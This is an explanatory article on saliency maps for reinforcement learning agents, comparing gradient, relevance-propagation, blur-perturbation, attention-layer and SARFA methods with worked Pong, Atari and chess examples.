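# Feature salience in reinforcement learning agents and its comparison with human attention

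## Agents, decisions and what salience means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Feature salience is a number that measures how much one part of the agent's input (a pixel, an object on a screen, a named quantity) influenced what the agent did or predicted. A saliency map shows these numbers for one input as a picture or table. Researchers use these maps to look for the basis of an agent's decisions, which is otherwise hard to find because most modern agents are neural networks, and nobody can explain a decision by reading their weights. Some researchers also compare the maps with recordings of where people look when they play the same game as the agent.

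Work on salience is part of explainable reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers in this field and sorts them first by whether they explain an agent's overall behavior, one stretch of play, or one action in one situation. A saliency map starts from a single situation, though people often use it to draw conclusions about a stretch of play or the agent's overall behavior.

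### A Pong agent

Pong is an early video game based on table tennis. The screen shows a ball, two paddles and the score. The agent moves one paddle and a simple built-in program moves the other. At each step the agent receives the current situation, called the state, picks one of three actions (up, down or stay), and gets a reward: +1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one, and 0 otherwise. The next state depends partly on the agent's action.

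Almost every step of Pong brings a reward of 0, so an agent that looked only at the next reward would have no reason to move. What it tries to maximise instead is the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent mildly prefers reaching it sooner. With $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

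Four further terms describe what the agent computes. The policy is the rule that turns a situation into probabilities of actions. The state value, $V$, is the return that the agent can expect from a situation if it goes on following its policy. The Q-value, $Q$, is the return it can expect if it first takes one particular action and follows its policy after that. The advantage is the difference between the two, $A = Q - V$, so it measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that situation. Suppose that the ball is coming towards the upper corner on the agent's side. With invented numbers:

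| Action | Probability under the policy | Q-value | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.26 |
| Stay | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.34 |
| Down | 0.1 | −0.6 | −1.14 |

The state value is the average of the Q-values weighted by the probabilities, which is 0.54. The advantages, weighted in the same way, always average to zero. Now suppose the agent has just hit the ball and it is flying away. The state value may still be 0.54, but the paddle's movements over the next few steps hardly matter, so all three Q-values are close to 0.54 and all three advantages are close to zero.

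### What a salience score depends on

The salience of feature $i$ is the size of the difference between $f(s)$, some output of the agent in situation $s$, and $f(s_{-i})$, the same output when feature $i$ is removed from the input. (Some methods instead use the gradient, which is the response to a vanishingly small change in the input.) Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 explanation methods for machine-learning models work by simulating the removal of features, and that the way a method removes features is a separate choice from the model behaviour it explains. With agents that receive images, researchers also have to decide what counts as a feature. A salience score means little unless we know which output was measured, how features were removed and what counted as a feature.

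As the two Pong situations suggest, a map for the state value and a map for the advantage can differ on the same frame. Neither is the correct one, because they explain different outputs. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on the racing game Enduro. The difference was easy to check because one branch of the network estimates the state value and another the advantages. On a frame with no cars close ahead, the value map marked the score and the road, especially the horizon where new cars appear, while the advantage map was nearly empty. On a frame with a car immediately in front, the advantage map marked the car.

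In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) drew separate maps for policy and state value. They found that the regions that mattered most to the policy were generally very different from those that mattered to the value estimate.

The output being explained can be something that the network does not compute. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, separate an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour, and predictions of those outcomes. The same feature can be important to one of these and irrelevant to another. Their example is a self-driving car that follows road signs, each giving a direction and a distance. At the first junction the sign points right and the car turns right, so the sign influences behaviour. The route to the left is exactly as long, so the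 sign has no influence on the outcome, the distance travelled. The distance printed on the sign has no effect on a car that only follows directions, but an observer could use it to predict how long the trip will take.

Greydanus and colleagues' agent received an image of 80 by 80 pixels, which gives 6,400 features if each pixel counts as one. That is too many to read individually, so researchers group them. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add up the salience of all pixels that belong to the same object. In Pong this gives five totals, one each for the ball, the agent's paddle, the opponent's paddle and the two players' score displays. They followed these totals through training in their own version of the game. The score displays dominated first, then the ball, then the opponent's paddle, and the agent's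 own paddle came last, at about the time when play improved. Such totals are much easier to follow than heat maps, but a large object can have a high total just because it has more pixels.

Some features do not correspond to any pixels. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that receive objects and relations between objects, such as the vertical distance between the two paddles in Pong. One of their Pong agents based its moves on that distance. A pixel map could at best have marked both paddles, without showing that the agent was using the distance between them.

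A network trained on complete inputs has no built-in response to a missing feature, so any method that removes a feature has to simulate its absence. Covert and colleagues list several options: a neutral value, an average over values the feature might have taken, or a separate model trained without the feature. For images, the usual substitute is a blur or a patch of plain colour. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) points out that this produces an image the game could not have produced, and that the network's output for it may not be well defined.

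Two common ways of removing a feature by averaging also have problems when features are correlated, as they are in Pong. The built-in opponent follows the ball, so the ball's height can be predicted almost exactly from the height of the opponent's paddle. If a method averages over the ball heights that are likely given everything else on the screen, it puts the ball back almost where it was, and the score will be close to zero even for an agent that relies on the ball. If the method averages over all heights regardless of the paddle, the score will be large, but most of the situations in the average could never occur.

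The road-sign car makes the same point with simpler numbers. Beechey and colleagues consider two assumptions about what the car does when part of the sign is unreadable:

- On the first assumption, the car follows the direction if it can read it and otherwise picks at random. Hiding the direction lowers the probability of a right turn from 1 to 0.5, and hiding the distance does nothing.
- On the second, either piece of information is enough for a right turn. Hiding the direction alone changes nothing, and neither does hiding the distance alone. Only when both are gone does the probability fall to 0.5.

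The car behaves the same way in both cases when the whole sign is in view. Under the second assumption, a method that hides one feature at a time would give both features a score of zero, which is wrong because the car needs the sign. Beechey and colleagues' method splits the credit equally between the two features in that case.

### Why sequences of decisions are harder to explain than image labels

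Most salience methods come from image classification, where a network labels each picture independently and each picture has a right answer. Atrey and colleagues stress that an agent, by contrast, selects a series of actions whose effects can interact over long periods. They also note that people use salience maps to explain an agent's behaviour over many frames, not just its output for one.

Delayed reward is one reason salience maps are hard to judge. When a Pong agent wins a point, the decisive move may lie dozens of frames back, and nothing in the game identifies it. The problem is worse in Skiing, another Atari game. Delfosse and colleagues describe its reward as a small penalty at every step for elapsed time, plus a large sum at the end for the gates the skier went through. Without extra rewards along the way, their ordinary agents did worse than random play. A map of such an agent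 could mark the flags or ignore them, and a reader could not tell from one frame whether that was sensible, because the answer depends on a reward that comes at the end of the run.

An agent's actions, unlike a classifier's outputs, also help determine which inputs it receives next. This matters in Pong, where Delfosse and colleagues found a correlation above 99% between the height of the opponent's paddle and the height of the ball. An agent that relies on the ball and one that relies on the opponent's paddle will therefore play almost alike, and ordinary games rarely produce a situation that distinguishes them. When the researchers made the opponent invisible but left it playing, standard agents that had scored well fell to the level of random play. Earlier maps of these agents had marked the ball and both paddles, which looked reasonable.

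Some of that collapse could come from unfamiliarity, since the agents had never encountered a screen with only one paddle. But the shortcut is probably real. *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents trained in a home-made Pong against an opponent that always tracked the ball. The agents seemed to use the opponent's paddle as an extra clue to the ball's position and to generalise poorly as a result. Giving agents objects instead of pixels only partly solves the problem. In tests on simplified Atari games, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) found that object-based inputs helped mainly when a game's appearance changed, and that shortcuts persisted when its dynamics changed.

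A single frame of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction or speed, so the agent also needs information from earlier frames. Delfosse and colleagues' standard agents received the last four frames at once. Greydanus and colleagues' agent received one frame at a time and carried a memory of 256 numbers from step to step. A salience map of the current frame leaves out that memory. To gauge its importance, Greydanus and colleagues shrank the memory by 1% at each step and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks, the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They rightly call the result preliminary, because the policy may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment, whether or not it affects memory.

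### What salience is not

Papers on agents often use "attention" to mean salience. Beylier and colleagues' "attention trajectories", for example, are salience totals tracked over training. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims based on saliency maps of agents, and in every one the researchers took the salient areas to be the agent's focus. Using the word "attention" suggests a similarity to human attention before anyone has compared the two. Human attention is the selection of some things over others for further processing. Eye position reveals only part of it, since a player can keep track of the ball from the corner of the eye. Salience is calculated from a network's inputs and outputs.

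A third use of the word "attention" is for a neural network layer that computes a weight for each part of its input and mixes the parts in proportion to the weights. Some game-playing agents have such layers, and their designers display the weights as saliency maps. Atrey and colleagues list these maps as a separate type, which seems right because a high weight does not guarantee any influence on the action. The weight sets how much of a region's content enters the mixture, but later layers may discard that content.

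Finally, psychologists call a stimulus salient when it stands out from its surroundings, like a red dot among green ones. A feature's salience to an agent need not depend on whether it stands out. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to the top of Atari frames, whose brightness encoded the move that a strong agent would make. Agents trained with the hints learned to depend on them, and the saliency maps marked them clearly. Those pixels are useless to a person who does not know the code, however bright they are.

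### Four questions about a saliency map

People ask saliency maps to do several jobs, and a map can be good at one and bad at another. Take a Pong agent that depends entirely on the opponent's paddle. A map that marks only that paddle reflects the network well and could help an engineer to find the fault, but it would disagree with the gaze of any player who follows the ball. The jobs correspond to four questions:

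- Fidelity: does the map reflect what the network itself computes?
- Claims about learning: does the map support a statement about what the agent has learned, one that should hold in situations other than the one on the screen?
- Usefulness to people: does the map help someone to predict the agent, to judge it or to find its faults?
- Match with people: does the map mark the same things that people attend to when they do the same task?

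## Measuring how an agent reacts to changes in what it sees

Researchers score the pixels in an agent's input in four main ways. They compute the gradient of an output with respect to each pixel, pass the output's value back through the network layer by layer, blur parts of the image and measure the agent's reaction, or build the agent with an attention layer whose weights they can display. Saulières calls the first three methods post-hoc because they work on an agent that has finished learning, whereas an attention layer has to be there from the start of training.

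### Gradients

The oldest method comes from image classification. *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues, 2019) traces it to work published in 2013. The score of pixel $i$ is the size of the derivative $\partial f / \partial x_i$, where $x_i$ is the pixel's brightness and $f$ is one output of the network, such as the Q-value of an action. A derivative of 0.3 means that brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.003. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes the derivatives for all pixels in one backward pass, so a full map takes little compute. Wang and colleagues made their maps of Enduro this way.

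A gradient treats every pixel as free to change independently of the others, but most small changes to a Pong frame produce images that the game could not, such as one with grey specks on the black background or a ball that is brighter on one side. Only a few produce possible frames, with the ball or a paddle in a slightly different place. The gradient points in the direction that makes the output rise fastest, and Greydanus and colleagues object that this direction tends to lead away from realistic images. A high score on a background pixel may only mean that the output would react to a grey speck there, which never appears in Pong.

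They found that gradient maps of Atari agents were generally poor. Nikulin and colleagues call such maps mathematically sounder than their own but extremely noisy. A common remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to several copies of the image and averages their gradients. This makes the map smoother, but the noisy copies are no more realistic than the images that caused the problem.

Another limitation of gradients is that they describe how the output varies around the current image, which is different from explaining the output itself, as Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. Suppose that part of a network computes $\min(1, 4x)$ from the ball's brightness $x$, which is 0.8. Making the ball slightly brighter or darker has no effect because $4x$ is far above 1. The gradient is therefore zero, even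 though erasing the ball would take the result from 1 to 0.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an image classifier's output among the input pixels. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the output, $f(x)$. Each neuron then distributes its relevance among the neurons that feed it, layer by layer, back to the pixels. The total relevance must stay the same at every layer, so the pixel scores add up to $f(x)$.

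In the simplest version, a neuron divides its relevance in proportion to what each input contributed when the network ran. If neuron $i$ has activation $a_i$ and its connection to neuron $k$ has weight $w_{ik}$, it contributed $a_i w_{ik}$, and it gets back

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k .$$

The relevance of neuron $i$ is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a network of seven neurons: inputs 1 to 3, middle neurons 4 to 6, and output neuron 7. With invented numbers, let the output be 0.80, made up of contributions of 0.60, 0.30 and −0.10 from neurons 4, 5 and 6. Those contributions become their relevances. Suppose that input 1 contributed three times as much as input 2 to neuron 4, and that neurons 5 and 6 each drew equally on their inputs:

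| Relevance passed back by | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neuron 4 | 0.45 | 0.15 | not connected | 0.60 |
| Neuron 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Neuron 6 | not connected | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Score of the input | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Bach and colleagues show that conservation, the requirement that relevance scores add up to the model's output, is too weak to guarantee accuracy. Suppose a model adds two contributions, +3 and −1, to get 2. Scores of 3 and −1 satisfy conservation, but so do scores of 1.5 and 0.5, which divide the output in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The second pair does not show that one input lowered the output. A relevance map therefore depends on the rule for dividing relevance, so readers need to know which rule the researchers used.

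For Atari agents, both Lapuschkin and colleagues and Beylier and colleagues used a rule that divides relevance among positive contributions only, so their maps can show only what supported an output, not what counted against it. The rule also fails at the first layer, because a black pixel has the value zero and would never receive any relevance. Both teams therefore divide relevance in that layer according to the squared weights of the connections, so that a pixel's share doesn't depend on its brightness.

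The agents that Lapuschkin and colleagues studied estimate a Q-value for every action from the last four frames. The researchers passed the highest Q-value back through the network to score each pixel in each frame, then added up each pixel's scores over the four frames. The resulting picture is easy to read, but it doesn't show whether the ball's current position or an earlier one mattered.

Their most striking example is Video Pinball. The agent scored better than people do by nudging the table, and it never used the flippers. The maps assigned no relevance to the flippers. At first the relevance lay on a pipe at the top right, which awards an extra ball after four passes, and on the icons at the bottom of the screen that count those passes. After the fourth pass, it moved from the icons to another pipe at the top left. Anyone watching the game can see the nudging, but the maps add the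 idea that the agent uses the icons to track its progress. That seems plausible, and altering the icons during play would test it.

A relevance map of a Q-value can also assign relevance to pixels when the choice of action barely matters. In the Pong situation where the ball is flying away, all three Q-values are close to 0.54. A map for "up" would divide that 0.54 among the pixels, even though moving up gains the agent almost nothing over the other actions.

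### Blurring part of the frame

Greydanus and colleagues wanted a method that makes a visible, local change to the image and records what happens. For a position $(i, j)$ in the current frame $I$, it works as follows:

1. Blur a copy of the whole frame. Call the copy $A$. The blur is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels.
2. Make a mask $M$, a grid of numbers between 0 and 1 that is highest at $(i, j)$ and falls off in a bell shape with a standard deviation of 5 pixels.
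3. Mix the two images pixel by pixel, $I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$, where $\odot$ means multiplying matching pixels. The result is blurred around $(i, j)$ and sharp elsewhere.
4. Run the network on $I'$, leaving all earlier frames as they were, and compare its outputs with those for $I$.

The method uses a blur because a grey square would remove the ball but also add edges and a colour that were not there before. Blurring the ball makes the agent less certain of where it is. Pong never draws a blurred ball, so this change is still unrealistic, though less so than the pixel changes that gradients measure.

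The comparison uses the network's pre-softmax outputs. The network first computes one unrestricted number for each action, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. If $\pi_u$ is the list of numbers before that step, the salience of the position is half the squared change:

$$S_\pi(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2} \, \lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I') \rVert^2$$

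Here is one score with invented numbers, for a blur centred on an approaching ball:

| Action | Output, original frame | Output, ball blurred | Change | Squared change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up | 2.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stay | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Down | 0.05 | 0.25 | +0.20 | 0.04 |

The squared changes add up to 1.04, so the score is 0.52. The blur lowers the probability of "up" from 0.70 to 0.44 and raises those of "stay" from 0.20 to 0.35 and "down" from 0.10 to 0.21. The score does not show that the agent became less likely to move up, because squaring removes the sign of each change.

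Greydanus and colleagues used the pre-softmax outputs because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. As a side effect, a blur can get a high score without changing how the agent acts. For example, if a blur lowered all three outputs by exactly 1, the probabilities would stay the same, but the score would be 1.5, almost three times the score of the ball.

They make a separate map for the value estimate, with half the squared change in $V$ as the score. If blurring the ball lowers the state value from 0.54 to 0.34, the score is 0.02. The network outputs the policy and the value together, so the same runs produce both maps. In their pictures, the policy map is blue and the value map is red. The two scores are on different scales, so a bright blue patch and a faint red one don't show that an object matters more to the policy than to the value.

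Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction of an 80 by 80 frame, then enlarged the result to full size. This takes 256 runs of the network per frame, compared with 6,400 for scoring every pixel. It loses little detail because the mask is wide. The mask has 61% of its peak strength five pixels from its centre and 14% at ten pixels, so each score describes a patch about a quarter as wide as the frame. An episode of 2,000 frames still needs about half a million runs.

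The score behind these maps approximates a gradient in one chosen direction, the direction of a local blur. Greydanus and colleagues suspect that this restriction makes the maps clearer than gradient maps. The restriction also means that an empty stretch of background gets no score, even when the agent acts because something is absent there, since blurring the area changes nothing.

### Agents with a known shortcut

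Nobody knows in advance which pixels an ordinary agent relies on, so Greydanus and colleagues built agents for which they had a good idea of the answer. They added "hint pixels" encoding a strong agent's move to the agents' frames, then trained the agents to predict the strong agent's policy by supervised learning (from examples) rather than from reward. They trained control agents the same way, but with random hint pixels.

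Training stopped after 3 million frames, when all the agents scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps differed clearly in all three games they tried. The maps of the agents with real hints marked the hint pixels, though in some frames they marked the ball as well. (The researchers also showed a pair of these agents to students, to see whether the maps would help them.)

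This is good evidence that the blur method can expose a shortcut that can't be seen by watching the agent play. But the case was easy, because the hints were always in the same place, well away from the other objects, and a single hint was enough to reveal the answer. An ordinary frame has several moving objects that carry overlapping information, and success with hint pixels does not show that the method ranks those objects correctly. The agents' reliance on the hints is also inferred from how they were trained, which leaves a small gap in the argument. Scrambling the hints shown to a trained agent and measuring its score would have tested that reliance directly.

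### Memory

Blurring one frame does not change what the agent remembers of earlier frames. Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent beat the built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's paddle and almost nothing else, not even the approaching ball. The researchers suggest that the agent needs little information from each frame because the ball and the opponent move deterministically. But the agent may also have stored the ball's course in memory. Blurring the ball in a single frame would then have little effect, even if the agent depends on the ball.

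This is why they also ran the test that shrinks the memory by 1%. The memory is the cell state of an LSTM, a network layer that carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. These numbers have no spatial arrangement, so they cannot be blurred. Shrinking them slightly reduces the memory's influence relative to the encoding of the current frame.

In Pong and Breakout, disturbing the agent's memory had the largest effect just before the ball met the paddle. The role of memory in Space Invaders was less clear. Greydanus and colleagues caution that any disturbance might matter most just before the ball meets the paddle. This could be tested by shrinking the encoding of the current frame by 1% at the same steps. If the effect peaked at the same moment, the original peak would not be evidence that memory plays a special role.

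### Attention layers

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, took a different approach and built an agent whose design produces a map at every step. A vision network turns each Atari frame into a grid of 27 by 20 locations. Each location $(i,j)$ has two lists of numbers, a key $K_{ij}$ and a value $V_{ij}$ (unrelated to the state value), and both include a code for the location's position. A second network, an LSTM, supplies a query $q$ based on its state at the previous step. The attention layer compares the query with every key, turns the results into weights, and uses the weights to add up the values:

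$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q \cdot K_{ij})}{\sum_{i',j'} \exp(q \cdot K_{i'j'})}, \qquad a = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij} V_{ij}$$

The weights $A_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1 over the 540 locations. They form the attention map when overlaid on the frame. The current frame reaches the part of the network that picks the action only through the weighted sum $a$. The agent has four such queries, called heads, so there are four maps per frame.

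A weight close to zero limits a location's influence, because the location then adds almost nothing to the sum. Mott and colleagues checked this by setting every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero and rescaling the rest. On Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Seaquest and Space Invaders, the agents scored about as well as before, so they evidently did not need the dim areas of the maps.

High weights are harder to interpret. Suppose one location has a weight of 0.8 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2. They contribute 0.08 and 0.40 to the sum, so the first location looks four times as bright but contributes a fifth as much. A location's value can also depend on more than the pixels beneath it, because the vision network has its own memory, which mixes neighbouring locations from one step to the next. Information about an object can therefore drift across the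 grid.

Mott and colleagues therefore compared their maps with blur salience, measured on the probabilities after the softmax. On frames from Ms. Pac-Man, the salience for the policy lay mostly around the player and coincided with one head's map. The salience for the state value coincided with another head's map, which marked paths further ahead. The match is encouraging, but it was judged by eye on example frames.

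They also pasted an extra fish into the image of Seaquest, a submarine game, at a time and place where none ever appeared in training. The agent's attention moved to the fish, and the agent approached it and fired. The fish existed only in the image, so the shot could not destroy it, and the agent turned back and fired again. The fish clearly influenced the agent's actions, but an agent without an attention layer might have reacted the same way, so this is better evidence about the agent than about the attention weights.

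Attention maps can mark locations that a blur would miss. In Space Invaders, one head kept high weights on spots to either side of the player's ship, and the agent dodged when a bullet crossed one of them. Until a bullet arrives, these spots, which Mott and colleagues call trip wires, contain nothing to blur. However, the maps omit some of the LSTM's inputs, namely its own queries, the previous action and the previous reward. Mott and colleagues accept that their maps may not give a complete explanation. It seems best to read a weight as how much information from a location reaches the next stage, and to use a perturbation to test whether that information made a difference.

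Nikulin and colleagues made a smaller change to a standard Atari network. They added a module that multiplies the vision network's output at each location by a positive weight, and the weights need not sum to 1. To map these weights onto the frame, they shade the whole area that feeds each location. These areas are large in the standard network, so the maps are coarse. Only differences in brightness within a map are informative, because every weight is about 0.69 even when all the module's parameters are zero.

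A second version with smaller areas gave much sharper maps but played worse. On the shooting game BeamRider, it averaged 866 points against 6,634 for the coarse version. Part of the drop comes from a step the sharp version needs to fit in memory, which adds up its output over all locations. That step alone reduced the coarse version's score to 3,356. Nikulin and colleagues evaluated the maps against recordings of human gaze, but this comparison cannot show whether a weight measures influence on the agent.

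### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

All of these methods date from 2019 or earlier, but the three post-hoc ones remain in use. In a paper that first appeared in late 2025, Beylier and colleagues use relevance propagation as their main method because it gives sharper maps than gradients and takes less computation than perturbation. They repeat their main analyses with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. In Breakout, for example, all four methods show that agents trained to estimate Q-values came to rely heavily on the bricks, more than agents that learn a policy directly.

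That agreement is reassuring, but it concerns salience summed over whole objects and tracked during training. Maps that disagree pixel by pixel can still give similar totals. Beylier and colleagues also argue that these totals alone cannot show that the policy uses a feature, and they pair them with tests of behaviour. Their comparison leaves out attention-layer maps, probably because only agents designed to produce such maps have them.

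Gradients are also used in training. In *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn from images before being given a task. At each round of training, they compute the gradient of the Q-value with respect to the pixels, keep only the highest-ranked pixels and mask the rest. They then train the image encoder so that its output for the masked image can be used to predict the next situation and, once that is known, the action that led to it. This is meant to make the encoder focus on the parts of the image that matter to how the situation changes. A noisy saliency map is good enough for this purpose if the agent performs better as a result, but explaining a decision requires a map that is accurate for that particular frame.

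## Explaining the chosen action rather than the whole situation

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) includes a chess position in which White's best move puts a bishop on b6, where it attacks Black's rook and queen at the same time. The move works because a white knight guards b6. White's queen, on d1, has no part in the tactic, but removing it makes White's prospects much worse whatever White plays, so the state value and the Q-value of every move fall. Greydanus and colleagues' score therefore marks the queen as salient. So does object saliency, a 2018 method by Iyer and colleagues that measures how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls.

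The queen affects how well White stands, but it doesn't explain why White should play the bishop move, which remains about as good relative to the other moves when the queen is removed. Puri and colleagues designed a score for this narrower question and called it Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA).

Most of the chess examples use Stockfish 10, an engine that combines a heuristic evaluation of positions with a search through possible moves. Stockfish 10 was not trained by reinforcement learning, but SARFA needs only a Q-value for each move, so it works for any agent that can supply these values. Chess also suits the method because removing a piece usually leaves a position that the engine can evaluate normally, whereas an agent may not be able to evaluate a blurred frame of Pong normally.

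### How SARFA computes a score

Let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest Q-value in situation $s$, which is the one the agent takes. To score a feature, SARFA perturbs it (by removing a chess piece or blurring a patch of an Atari frame) and computes the agent's Q-values in the resulting situation $s'$. It then calculates the score from the two sets of Q-values.

Specificity is the drop in the chosen action's share of a softmax over all actions:

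$$P(s,\hat a) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(s,b)}}, \qquad \Delta p = P(s,\hat a) - P(s',\hat a)$$

These shares measure only how the action compares with the alternatives, and that comparison determines the agent's choice because it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. If a perturbation lowers every Q-value by the same amount, the shares stay the same and $\Delta p$ is zero, which is why SARFA's saliency map does not highlight the white queen.

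Relevance is meant to deal with a different piece, a black pawn on c6. Removing it makes another bishop move, to b4, more attractive, while the move to b6 is worth as much as before. SARFA computes a second softmax, $P_{\text{rem}}$, over the remaining actions only, and measures how much it changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

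$$D = \sum_{a \neq \hat a} P_{\text{rem}}(s',a) \, \ln \frac{P_{\text{rem}}(s',a)}{P_{\text{rem}}(s,a)}, \qquad K = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

$K$ is 1 when the remaining actions keep the same standing relative to one another, and it approaches 0 as that standing changes. The salience of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two quantities, which is low if either of them is low:

$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

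Because the score depends on $\hat a$, a SARFA map explains one move rather than the whole position. Puri and colleagues drew maps for the three best moves in one position. The pawn on g7 stood out only on the map for a queen move that protected it.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent has three actions with Q-values of 2, 1 and 0, so it takes action 1, whose softmax share is 0.67. The table shows three perturbations. A behaves like removing the knight, B like removing the queen and C like removing the pawn. The last two columns give the older scores for comparison. The first is half the squared change in all the Q-values, which is Greydanus and colleagues' formula applied to Q-values. The second is the drop in the Q-value of action 1.

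| Perturbation | Q-values afterwards | Share of action 1 | Δp | K | SARFA | Half squared change | Drop in Q of action 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0, 1, 0 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 | 2.0 | 2 |
| B | 1, 0, −1 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| C | 2, 1, 3 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 4.5 | 0 |

In C, the relative shares of actions 2 and 3 change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.12 and 0.88, which gives $D = 0.83$ and $K = 1/1.83 = 0.55$. C would score 0.59 without the relevance term (with $K$ fixed at 1), so the term lowers the score by about a fifth. The feature in C still scores three-quarters as much as the feature in A, even though it has no effect on the value of the chosen action. The relevance term is a much weaker filter than the description of relevance suggests. It is even weaker when $\Delta p$ is small, since the same $K$ lowers the score by only 4% when $\Delta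 p = 0.05$.

SARFA is best implemented with the formula from Puri and colleagues. In an appendix to their preprint *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) print $K$ as the KL divergence itself. That formula would score A at 0 and C at 0.56, which reverses their order. The journal version (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) has $1/(1+D)$ but swaps the two distributions inside the divergence. The swap has only a small effect here, with C scoring 0.46.

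### Should a feature count for ruling out a rival?

In *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (2020), a web page about the method, Puri and colleagues argue that the c6 pawn is irrelevant to the bishop's move to b6 because that move loses ground only because another move improves. The worked example shows why someone might disagree. After perturbation C, action 3 has the highest Q-value, so the agent would take it instead of action 1. The perturbed feature alone kept action 3 from being the best choice, so it is odd to call that feature irrelevant to the decision.

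Research on how people explain things gives this objection some support. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents, draws on work in philosophy and psychology holding that good explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why a building caught fire usually wants to know why it caught fire when the buildings around it did not. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) uses the terms fact, for what happened, and foil, for the alternative the questioner has in mind. If the foil is action 3, the feature in C fully answers the question.

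*Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (2020) builds this idea into an agent. It explains a preference for action $a$ over action $b$ by splitting the difference $Q(s,a) - Q(s,b)$ into parts that must add up to the whole. The parts come from the agent's predictions about what will follow each action, so they are not input features, but the same difference can serve as the output in a perturbation test:

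| Perturbation | Change in action 1's lead over action 2 | Change in action 1's lead over action 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | from 1 to −1 | from 2 to 0 |
| B | none | none |
| C | none | from 2 to −1 |

Like SARFA, this comparison assigns no salience to the queen, but it does so without a relevance term. It also shows that the feature in C explains why the agent chose action 1 over action 3, but not over action 2. The single SARFA score of 0.48 does not distinguish between these two cases.

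The reasons for leaving such features out are mostly practical. A chess position often has dozens of legal moves, and a map that marked every piece that spoils one of them could cover much of the board. A player studying a tactic wants to see the pieces that make it work, so the choice is reasonable for helping players solve puzzles, a use for which Puri and colleagues also tested their maps. But it is a bad choice for predicting what an agent would do if something on the board changed, because removing the feature in C changes the agent's action, as removing the feature in A does.

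SARFA does not apply either principle consistently, though. A softmax depends only on the differences between Q-values, so Q-values of 0, 1 and 0 produce the same shares as 2, 3 and 2. In the latter case, the chosen action has the same value as before, and both rivals have gained 2. The feature matters only because it kept the rivals' values lower, yet SARFA still gives it the full 0.62. The relevance term responds only when the rivals' values change relative to each other, and here both rose by the same amount. If the agent has only two actions, the single rival's share of the remaining softmax is always 1, so $K$ never changes.

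This would be hard to fix within the same design, because the property that removes the queen from the map also lets some rival-blocking features back in. To tell the two cases apart, the score would have to depend on whether the chosen action's own Q-value fell, but that value also falls when the queen disappears.

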